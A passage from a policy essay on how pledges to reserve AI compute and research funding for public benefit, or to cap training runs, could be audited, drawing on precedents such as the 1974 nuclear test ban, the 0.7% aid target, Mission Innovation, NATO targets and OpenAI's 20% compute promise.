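The categories in Dean and Larsen's disclosure are a poor measure of public benefit. "Serving customers" covers both hospitals and advertising agencies, and the table would not show how much compute went to clean energy. The companies the disclosure was designed for also use only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Banks, universities and smaller firms use much of the rest, and many of them rent it.

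A national system would therefore have to begin with data centres and cloud companies. A chip registry would supply the total number of chips. Under a 15% rule, a company that hid 20,000 of its 100,000 chips would owe 12,000 chips' worth of beneficial work instead of 15,000, so hidden chips matter even if nobody uses them for anything dangerous.

Cloud companies already keep many of the records that auditors would need. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors add up each customer's compute use from allocation logs, bills and usage data to help the United States enforce its chip export rules. Customers could stay under a limit by dividing their work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. With a reserved share, two providers could both claim the same project. Giving each project a single registration number and attaching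 it to every job would help with both problems.

These records show who used the chips but rarely why, so the customer would have to state the project's purpose when registering it. The customer would also have to keep evidence that an auditor could examine, such as a research plan or a contract with a hospital. Unlike Dean and Larsen's auditors, a national auditor could ignore most of the private work in a data centre. A bank that doesn't claim its fraud-detection model as public-benefit work would only have to report how many hours it used, and nobody would need to look at the model.

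The treatment of doubtful cases would also have to change. The cautious choice under a cap on capability research is to count a doubtful project as capability work, while under a reserved share it is to leave the project out of the beneficial total. A safety project that also makes models stronger would then count against the company under both rules, which is harsh but gives companies less reason to relabel their work. With a third category for unresolved cases, the government could publish a range for the share, such as 13% to 15%, while the auditor investigated them.

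Auditors could check the claims by sampling. Catching an illegal training run means finding a few false records among a great many honest ones, but checking a share only requires a good estimate of the average. Suppose auditors choose 400 of the claimed chip-hours at random, trace each one to its project and reject a fifth. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.04

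So between 16% and 24% of the claimed hours were probably ineligible, and a reported share of 15% was really about 12%. A sample of 400 checks would work for a country of any size. However, the estimate depends on the auditors' judgement, and a larger sample would not correct a lenient definition of public health.

Hospitals and tax offices could not open their records to everyone who wanted to check a claim, but secure hardware might help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that issue receipts for the jobs a chip has run. An operator could combine a month of receipts into a single statement, for example that a group of chips had run only simulations unrelated to AI. A similar receipt could confirm that a hospital's approved diagnostic model ran for 50,000 hours without revealing patient data, though it would not show whether the diagnoses were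 any good.

The results of reserved computing can also be put to a different use later. A university might use reserved hours to build a model of how patients respond to drugs, then license it to an insurer for setting prices. An AI company might buy millions of conversations from a public chatbot as training data. Dean and Larsen's log has a field for customer work that feeds into training, and a national register could have one where projects report any later use of their models or data. Auditors would have to check again a year or two later whether the reports were still accurate.

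The auditor should not report to the ministry that is trying to meet the target. A national audit office that answers to the legislature would be better, and foreign reviewers could recheck part of its sample. Other countries would still rely on the government being audited for the underlying records, unless they had their own access to the data centres.

### Following the money

The sample pledge also reserves 10% of research spending. Governments have more experience tracking money by purpose, especially climate spending. They usually tag each project by its aims.

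The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks governments that give foreign aid to score each project against aims such as gender equality or reducing greenhouse gas emissions. A project scores 2 if the aim is its principal objective, meaning the project would not have gone ahead without it. It scores 1 if the aim is significant but not the main reason for the project, and 0 if the project does not target it. The score applies to the whole project and does not measure how much of the money served the aim. A government that wants a total in dollars must choose what share of each "significant" project's funding to count. Some have counted 40%, others 50% or 100%.

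The European Union turned the scores into fixed percentages for its own budget. It counts 100% of spending that makes a large contribution to climate goals, 40% of spending that makes a moderate one and none of the rest. A €10 million project in the middle category therefore adds €4 million to the climate total, regardless of how much of the money actually helps meet those goals.

The EU promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the European Commission reported that the EU had spent €216 billion, or 20.1%. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors concluded that this figure was at least €72 billion too high and that the true share was probably around 13%. More than 80% of the excess came from farm subsidies, which made up half of the reported climate spending even though farming emissions had not fallen since 2010. The total also included money that the EU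 had planned or committed but might never spend. In 2024 the auditors found that the EU might also have overstated the climate contribution of its pandemic recovery fund by at least €34.5 billion.

A government could easily overstate its AI spending in the same way. The smaller country described earlier spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, so its 10% target would be $120 million. If it tagged a $300 million general computing programme as making a moderate contribution to public health, 40% of the programme's budget, or $120 million, would count, and the country would meet its whole target. Overstating would be harder if the money went to smaller projects with narrower aims. The government could also require separate budgets for the parts of a large programme and count only the money the health researchers received.

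Company spending is harder to check because most firms have never tagged research by social purpose. But many governments offer tax relief for research, and companies that claim it must document what they spent. A tax office could add a question about the research's purpose to the claim form. Lying would be risky, since the office could reopen the company's tax return. The form would still miss companies that don't claim the relief, as well as research that companies pay for abroad.

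### How totals grow without any new work

Even with honest labels, the result can depend substantially on accounting rules, such as which baseline year the country compares its later performance with. Suppose beneficial projects used 12% of its AI compute in 2024, 6% in 2025 while a large public machine was out of service, and 11% in 2026. If they use 15% in 2027, the gain is 9 percentage points from 2025 but only 3 from 2024. A government choosing its own baseline would pick 2025. Using the average of the three years gives a gain of about 5 points and reduces the effect of one unusual year. Negotiators should use years that ended before the talks began, or a government could postpone a few hospital projects to lower its baseline.

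Public money spent on private chips is easy to count twice. Suppose a government gives a university $10 million, and the university spends it on cloud computing at $2 per chip-hour, which buys 5 million chip-hours. The government reports $10 million for beneficial research, and the cloud company reports computing worth $10 million. Adding the two gives a contribution of $20 million, although taxpayers paid $10 million and the company sold its service at the normal price. The pledge could let the same project count towards both the money target and the compute target, but nobody should add the dollar value of the hours to the grant.

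Rented chips cause a similar problem because the owner and the renter may both report them. If a cloud company with 20,000 chips rents 5,000 to a medical laboratory, the true beneficial share is 25%. But if both organizations count the rented chips, their combined reports show 10,000 beneficial chips out of 25,000, or 40%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) avoids this double counting in its estimates by assigning compute to the developer that uses it. For example, computing that Google rents to Anthropic doesn't also count as available to Google's AI developers.

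A company can make its contribution look larger by offering capacity that nobody uses. Suppose customers use 7,000 of a company's 10,000 chips. The company offers 1,500 of the idle chips to universities, mostly at night, and announces that it has given 15% of its capacity to science. If the universities use only a third of those hours, the company delivers 7,500 chips' worth of computing in total, of which beneficial work makes up 500, or 6.7%. The sample pledge counts delivered hours, so the unused part of the offer would not count. Auditors would still have to check that the company doesn't run pointless calculations and register them as research to raise its share.

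The value of a discount depends on the price it is measured against. Suppose a cloud company advertises an H100 at $4 an hour, but most large customers negotiate a price of $2. The company sells a university 5 million hours at "half price" and reports a donation of $10 million. The university has paid the same price as most large customers, so the donation is worth nothing. If the company gave the hours away, they would be worth $20 million at the advertised price and $10 million at the usual one. Auditors could value the hours at the average price that similar customers paid, but they would need access to confidential contracts to calculate it.

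### Hours offered, hours used and results

A country also has to decide whether it must prove how much compute it reserved, how much was used or how much the public benefited. Suppose a health ministry reserves 100,000 chip-hours for a project to develop and run software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Hospitals and researchers use 60,000 of them. The software finds 5,000 cases in its first year, and doctors would have found 4,000 of those without it. The project could get credit for the 100,000 hours reserved, the 60,000 hours used or the 1,000 additional cases found.

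| Standard | Evidence | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hours allocated | Contracts and booking records | Making offers, including ones that few people can use |
| Hours used | Job logs, bills and power meters | Keeping chips busy |
| Results achieved | Evaluations against a baseline | Projects with quick and measurable benefits |

Allocated hours are the easiest measure to check, and they give a government credit within weeks. But the ministry would get the same credit if it never told the hospitals about the offer, or if the hospitals had no staff who could use the hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes computational power, a customer's capacity at a given moment, from compute, the work done over a period. A standard based on allocation measures capacity and relies on the assumption that the work will follow.

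Counting the chip-hours used removes the credit for offers that go unused, but it gives researchers no reason to be efficient. A team that found a way to train the X-ray model with half the chips would lose half of its credit. An auditor would also struggle to tell calculations repeated to earn credit from those repeated for ordinary reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that chips often redo calculations during training to save memory, so a run that the operator describes as 10^25 FLOP may take 1.5 × 10^25. According to Business Today, Anthropic also points out that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, so chip-hours are a poor measure of the effort it receives.

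The public cares about results, and measuring them would give a government credit for training nurses to use the software as well as for supplying chips. But results are slow to appear and hard to attribute. The figure of 1,000 extra patients depends on an estimate of what doctors would have done otherwise, and the ministry would want that estimate to be low. A failed search for a new antibiotic would get no credit, even if it had been worth trying. Safety research and epidemic defence would do particularly badly, because their success often means that something terrible does not happen, so a government judged by results would tend to choose tax chatbots over both.

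The best arrangement is probably to judge compliance by hours used and to use results to decide which projects continue. An invented clause for the sample pledge could read:

> *Counting.* Only chip-hours that registered projects use will count, and each will count once, whoever owns, rents or pays for the chips. Each year, the national audit office will trace 400 randomly chosen chip-hours from those claimed and reduce the claimed total by the share it rejects. It will value donated computing at the average price that similar customers paid. A project must report its results, including failures, within two years, or its later hours will not count.

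The last sentence requires projects to report but not to succeed, so a failed antibiotic project could keep its place. Weak projects could also survive for years by reporting failure, unless whoever approves them is willing to stop some.

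## Have earlier pledges like these been kept?

Governments and companies have made both kinds of pledge before, in nuclear testing, foreign aid, energy research, defence and AI. The United States and the Soviet Union probably kept to the best-known limit of this kind, a cap on the size of each nuclear test. The record on reserving money or compute is much worse, partly because those who made the pledges often decided what counted toward them.

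### A ceiling on nuclear tests

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, promising not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Like a limit on AI training runs, the treaty capped the size of each test but not the number of tests. Both countries said they were observing it from 1976, and they carried out about 500 more nuclear explosions before ratifying it in 1990.

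The 150-kiloton limit came from bargaining. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the defence secretary insisted on 150. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007) relays a different account from an American official, in which the US military wanted 600 and the two foreign ministers had settled on 200 before Nixon asked for 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored a limit of 75 just as easily. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen mostly because it interfered so little with the American weapons programme.

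The treaty's limit also didn't take effect for almost two years. The United States used the time to test warheads with two to seven times the permitted yield, and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. A training limit with a distant start date would give developers a similar reason to train their largest models before the limit took effect.

The negotiators finished the 1974 treaty in about three weeks, but they left out explosions for civil engineering, which the Soviet Union was using to create gas storage caverns and experiment with digging canals. Nobody could distinguish these from weapons tests, so the two countries spent another year and a half on a companion treaty that put the same 150-kiloton limit on each peaceful explosion. A group of simultaneous explosions could total 1,500 kilotons, but if the total passed 150, the other side could send observers to check that each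 one was within the limit. An exemption for medical or climate models would leave the same gap in a limit on AI training, and closing it afterwards could take longer than writing the original pledge.

#### Why the Americans suspected cheating

Each country estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, using a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local geology

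The Americans had worked out A and B from their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a bomb of the same size looked bigger there. American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

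To fix this, the treaty required the two countries to exchange the true yields of two past tests from each distinct area, so that they could calibrate the formula. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the Americans did not get the data until 1988. In the meantime, the US Air Force's scientific advisers adopted only about half the correction that the seismic evidence supported, to make sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests. As a result, tests near the limit looked like violations, and through most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches.

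The accusers thought the correction hid violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that the Carter administration had used it to turn readings of around 300 kilotons into compliant ones, and said that most of the suspicious tests came from a single Soviet site. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for geology.

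*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), which the US Congress requested from its Office of Technology Assessment, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. Some estimates above the limit are expected when a country complies but tests close to it, because the estimate for a test of exactly 150 kilotons will be too high about half the time. The overall pattern was consistent with compliance, but it could not show that every individual test was within the limit.

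Officials also misused the margin of error. They described the seismic method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings would fall between half and double the true yield, and some assumed a country could cheat anywhere within that range. But a country that cheats can't control whether a reading comes out too high or too low. With that margin and no systematic error, a 200-kiloton test would read as 150 kilotons or less about one time in five. The chance of five such tests all reading that low is about 1 in 2,600.

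Analysts could have reduced the random error by combining several kinds of seismic wave. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K,

combined factor = K^(1/√n)

If two independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of two, combining them gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. Inspectors could combine chip counts, power readings and job logs in the same way to estimate the size of a training run. This wouldn't correct an error that all the methods shared, such as a data centre missing from the declaration.

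#### Measuring on site

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic readings with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, timed how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, and used that to calculate the yield. The administration predicted that the estimate would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its tests. At the American test in Nevada, CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation by the United States, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons. American officials said the test had been within the limit. The White House nevertheless declared in a 1988 statement, held by the Reagan Library, that the two experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective. The countries then agreed on new rules that allowed on-site measurement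 of tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

Access to the test sites settled the dispute, but perhaps not because it allowed better technology. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that calibrated seismic stations could be about as accurate as CORRTEX. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Their account is partisan, since Paine worked for an environmental group, and it isn't independent of the Office's study, which van der Vink directed.

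A training limit would have the same trouble with borderline cases. A factor of 1.3 is close to the 30% accuracy that the European Commission accepts in developers' FLOP estimates. At that accuracy, a lawful run of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP could be estimated at 1.17 × 10^26. The 1974 treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year under what negotiators called the "whoops" clause. A training pledge should also specify how large an apparent breach must be to justify an accusation. Inspectors should start calibrating their methods on known runs when countries sign, without waiting for ratification.

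A much lower limit would be harder to monitor, as later efforts to ban all nuclear tests have shown. The global monitoring network can identify explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The network's operators could not establish the cause of two much smaller events. On-site inspections might have helped, but they will be available only once the 1996 treaty banning all tests enters into force.

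### The 0.7% aid target

In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to make their "best efforts" to give at least 0.7% of national income in official development assistance by the middle of the decade. The United States never accepted the figure. The OECD's aid committee, made up of the donors themselves, defines what counts as aid and publishes each member's total every year.

More than half a century later, most donors have never reached 0.7%. In 2024 the committee's members gave 0.33% of their combined income, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the target. If the other members had met it too, total aid would have more than doubled.

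Donors may count as aid the cost of housing refugees at home during their first year, even though the definition requires aid to come from governments, have development as its main purpose, and be a grant or a sufficiently cheap loan. Money spent on hotels for refugees in Britain may be well spent, but it doesn't fund development in poorer countries. Refugee housing made up about 13% of all reported aid in 2024, and more than a quarter of Britain's aid budget in 2022.

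Other entries show problems that a reserved share would also have, both in valuing what is given and in telling whether it is additional. Debt cancellation caused a large jump in reported aid in 2005, although some borrowers, such as Iraq, would not have repaid in full anyway. In 2021 donors could count surplus COVID-19 vaccines as aid at $6.72 a dose, even though they had bought them for their own citizens. A cloud company would be doing much the same if it filled the reserved share with computing hours it couldn't sell.

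Britain's experience with foreign aid shows that putting a pledge into law doesn't guarantee it will be kept. Britain met the target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid from 2013 to 2020 and made it law in 2015, but the law only requires a minister who misses the target to explain why to Parliament. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 and now plans to cut it to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. These cuts are easy to see because aid is reported every year under a common definition. With fifty years of data, anyone can see which countries fell short and by how much, even if they disagree about whether the cost of hosting refugees should count as aid.

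### Doubling clean-energy research

Mission Innovation is the closest precedent for a pledge that reserves research money but lets each country define what counts. Governments launched it at the Paris climate conference in 2015, and it grew to include 23 countries and the European Union. In its founding statement, each member promised to "seek to double" public spending on clean-energy research and development over five years and to report its progress every year.

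Each member chose its own baseline. According to Mission Innovation's (2019) country reports, these baselines followed national priorities and often covered only part of the energy research that governments report to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Austria counted only flagship projects, which had received an average of about $19 million a year. Its spending on those projects rose 90% in the first year, while its total spending on energy research rose 13% in five years.

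By its own account, Mission Innovation increased members' yearly spending by $5.8 billion, and a number of countries doubled theirs. It names six. ITIF's *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023) looked up the same countries in IEA data, adjusted for inflation and differences in prices:

| Country named as having doubled | 2015 (millions) | 2020 (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | $583 | $907 | +56% |
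| Chile | $13 | $6 | −52% |
| Japan | $2,874 | $3,311 | +15% |
| Netherlands | $265 | $409 | +54% |
| Norway | $300 | $297 | −1% |
| United Kingdom | $652 | $1,390 | +113% |

By this measure, only Britain doubled its spending. The other five may still have reported truthfully, because a government can double spending on a narrow programme while its total does not grow. The Netherlands reported an increase from $118 million to $242 million in three years, but that baseline was less than half its IEA figure. ClearPath, an American energy advocacy group, thought low baselines allowed some gaming. Baselines could also change. Japan's 2019 report gives a baseline of 45 billion yen for the 2016 fiscal year, while its Mission Innovation web page gives €222.6 million for 2013.

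ITIF, a Washington think tank that had advocated the doubling target, calls the initiative mostly talk, which is a little harsh. ITIF's headline finding, a 16% increase, is an average that gives Chile the same weight as the United States. The totals in its own table rise 27%, from $21.1 billion to $26.8 billion. That is still far short of double, and some of the increase would surely have happened without a pledge. The IEA data also leave out China and India, so nobody can use them to check the whole group.

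Well before the deadline, ITIF reported in *Omission Innovation 2.0* (2019) that members claimed to have added $4.6 billion by 2018, while IEA figures showed $2.6 billion. When members renewed the initiative in 2021, they dropped the doubling target rather than tightening the definition. Each member now "seeks to sustain, and wherever possible increase" its spending.

A growth target also puts countries that started high at a disadvantage. Finland's spending fell 45% as a share of its economy between 2015 and 2020, but it still ranked third among the members with data. Britain more than doubled its share and ranked thirteenth. This is a good reason to report both the level of a reserved share and its change from an independently checked baseline.

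### NATO's strict and loose percentages

NATO's newest spending target combines a strict definition with a loose one. At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, members agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5% is to go to core defence, which NATO has long defined and measured. Up to 1.5% can go to a much wider range of purposes, including protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and supporting innovation and the defence industry.

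A road or port can plausibly count toward the second category. In 2025 Italian politicians suggested that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might count because troops could cross it, and the American ambassador to NATO objected. Many members could probably reach much of the 1.5% by counting spending already in their budgets. NATO asks for yearly plans and will review the target in 2029, so it is too early to say whether members will keep the promise, though Spain's prime minister said at the time of the summit that 2.1% would be enough for his country.

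NATO's previous target, agreed in 2014, was for members to spend 2% of GDP on defence within ten years. Three members already spent that much. Well over half did by 2024, and NATO expected all members with armed forces to do so in 2025. This record is better than the aid target's, but most of the increase followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and fear of Russia probably did more than the target to raise spending.

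The split is worth copying in a pledge to reserve a share of compute or funding, because a country can't count a bridge toward the 3.5%. If governments reported the minimum for safety research separately, they could not improve their safety figure by stretching the definition of education.

### OpenAI's promise of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to that work over four years. The company did not publish how much compute it had secured or say how it would measure the 20%. The promise could have meant using a fifth of those chips for the whole four years, or a fixed budget of chip-hours to use over that period. OpenAI appointed no outside auditor to check whether it kept the promise in either sense.

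Even on the generous reading, the pledged share of compute would have shrunk quickly. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of the original stock is about 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two. A headline of "20% for safety" would by then be very misleading, even if no one had broken the promise.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute for its research. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised 20%. The four-year pledge runs until July 2027, and OpenAI kept doing safety research elsewhere in the company, so whether it has broken the pledge overall is open to dispute. But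 the available evidence suggests that it did not give the team the compute it had promised.

The sample pledge would avoid most of this confusion by reserving a percentage of the chip-hours delivered each year. A company would then have to reserve more as it grew, and the yearly report would show any shortfall early.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Also in 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model parameters from theft, and helping address society's greatest challenges. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple followed in 2024. The White House set up no system for checking what the companies did.

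In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

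The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Some of that gap may reflect how much companies publish, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe all their security measures.

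Some points were also easy to earn. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got the credit automatically because they made no models that produced either. The average for securing model parameters was 23% in the detailed results but 17% in the summary, because Palantir has full marks in the score table and zero in the summary's list. The ranking is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

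Companies scored poorly on the commitment most similar to reserving a share of compute and funding for public benefit. They had promised to support AI research on problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, to help students and workers benefit from AI, and to help citizens understand the technology. Each company could earn three points, and together the 16 companies earned 17 of a possible 48, or 35%. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, earned two points each. Five earned none, including Anthropic, which had a high overall score. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

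Even a full score would have shown very little about public benefit, because one suitable project could earn the point for research, however many chips it used and whether or not the company would have done it anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence is enough, fit each company's role, and require public reports, for instance after six months. These reports should help show whether companies have changed their behavior. If a pledge reserves a share of compute or funding, the reports would also need to give amounts.

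### What the cases have in common

| Pledge | Precision | Independent reporting | Cost of failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150-kiloton limit | High, but yields were hard to measure | Each country monitored the other | Accusations, and a rival free to test larger weapons | Probably kept |
| 0.7% for aid | Fairly high, with generous allowances | The OECD publishes comparable figures | Mostly embarrassment | Four countries met it in 2024 |
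| Mission Innovation | Low, since members chose their baselines | IEA data covered many members | Very little | One country doubled by 2020 in IEA data |
| NATO's 5% | High for 3.5%, low for 1.5% | NATO publishes comparable core figures | Weaker defences and angry allies | Due in 2035 |
| OpenAI's 20% | Low, with an undisclosed total | None | Bad publicity and unhappy staff | Reportedly not kept |
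| White House commitments | Low | None, until researchers did it | Bad publicity | Average score of 53% |

Precise definitions and outside reporting made failures easier to see but did not prevent them, as the foreign aid target shows best. Countries did better when failure could hurt them militarily, as with the nuclear limit and NATO's old 2% target. A country that quietly misses its target for beneficial compute would face no comparable military risk, so the reserved share looks more like the aid target.

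Six cases can't establish how often such pledges succeed. They were chosen because they resemble parts of the AI pledge and have well-known histories, and a different selection might have a better or worse record. The causes of success or failure are also hard to separate. The nuclear limit was precise, but it was also easy to keep, since both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads. Nobody can tell from this one treaty whether they would have respected a limit of 75 kilotons, let alone one that stopped work they badly wanted to do. The cases are better evidence about how pledges go wrong, because the same faults, such as self-chosen baselines, appear in very different fields.

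A training limit would also be harder to keep than the nuclear one. Seismic stations around the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP can take place in an ordinary-looking data centre without producing any signal that reaches another country. A fixed training limit would also weaken over time, because each FLOP yields more capability every year, whereas a kiloton did as much damage in 1990 as in 1974. Presidents Nixon and Ford accepted uncertain measurements because they thought a single undetected breach would bring the Soviet Union little advantage. A single oversized training run could bring a larger advantage, because its owner could copy the resulting model thousands of times and use it to help build the next one.

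## Would governments agree, and what would hold them to it?

No government has offered to limit the size of training runs. The United States and China, whose promises would matter most, have agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The United States says they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. In 2026 the pressure for restraint came mainly from people at AI companies and from countries with little frontier AI of their own.

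### The position in December 2026

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP, an American think tank, finds "pacing" too vague and suggests a meaning close to a reserved share. Under its proposal, once AI research done by AI passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff into serving users or making AI and society safer. None of IFP's 23 recommendations would set a ceiling on training runs.

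Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps: companies admit outside evaluators with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he accepted that the last step would be much harder, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and that he supports restricting its access to chips.

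A follow-up essay in November set out principles for legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objected that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and so pushes its rivals to race too.

President Trump rejected the September proposal within days, saying that America had to stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promoted a China-led network for open-source AI at a summit in New Delhi the same weekend. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A state newspaper's criticism is weaker evidence of a government's position than a president's refusal, but Beijing has not offered to limit training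 either.

Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American announcement did not define an incident, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards "global governance". War on the Rocks (2026) calls the arrangement a confidence-building measure, because it restrains neither country and has no verification or enforcement. Such measures can expand over time, as they did after the United States and the Soviet Union opened a crisis hotline in 1963, though the two countries did not add permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk until 1987.

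The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. His government had tightened limits on China's access to chips three days earlier. Another meeting was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

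Other governments want more. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, shared standards and possibly a new UN institution, which would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passed certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 endorsements, including from the leaders of Germany, Canada and South Africa, but none from the United States, China, Britain or France. The call doesn't specify the thresholds and isn't binding.

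The US administration has an accord with AI companies. On 3 December, officials met six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to set deadlines. By the end of the year the companies are to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety, and by the end of January a committee of each board should aim to have reviewed compliance (CNA, 2026). None of the steps announced that day limits training or reserves compute, but they could help a later pledge, since auditors already working inside a company could also check the size of its training runs.

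### Why each country is tempted to race

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that must each choose between restraint and racing. Each outcome's value combines the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the power a country would gain, and the cost of development. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower holds back | Follower races |
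|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race. But racing raises a country's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 if the other holds back, and from 0.6 to 1.0 if the other races. Without monitoring, both therefore race and get 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI companies as well. Companies in one country can escape the dilemma in a way that countries can't, because their government can bind them all by law.

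Monitoring changes the choice by giving the honest country a chance to restart before it loses its position. A cheat caught in time ends up in the ordinary race. If the chance of being caught is q, then

value of cheating = 3.2 − 2.2q

This falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when q is about 32%. The threat to restart is believable here because the honest country gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

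So inspectors can deter cheating without catching most of it. In the example, a 32% chance of detection is enough, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That would not reassure a government that fears even a single hidden run. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

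Mutual restraint also gets harder to maintain over time. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme would catch up in 8.6 months if it began after one year and in 5.7 months if it began after two. As inspectors have less time to detect cheating, deterring it takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth.

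| Change to the example | Last month in which restraint can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, near the end of the planned pause |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries have the same compute, though one is six months behind | Never holds |

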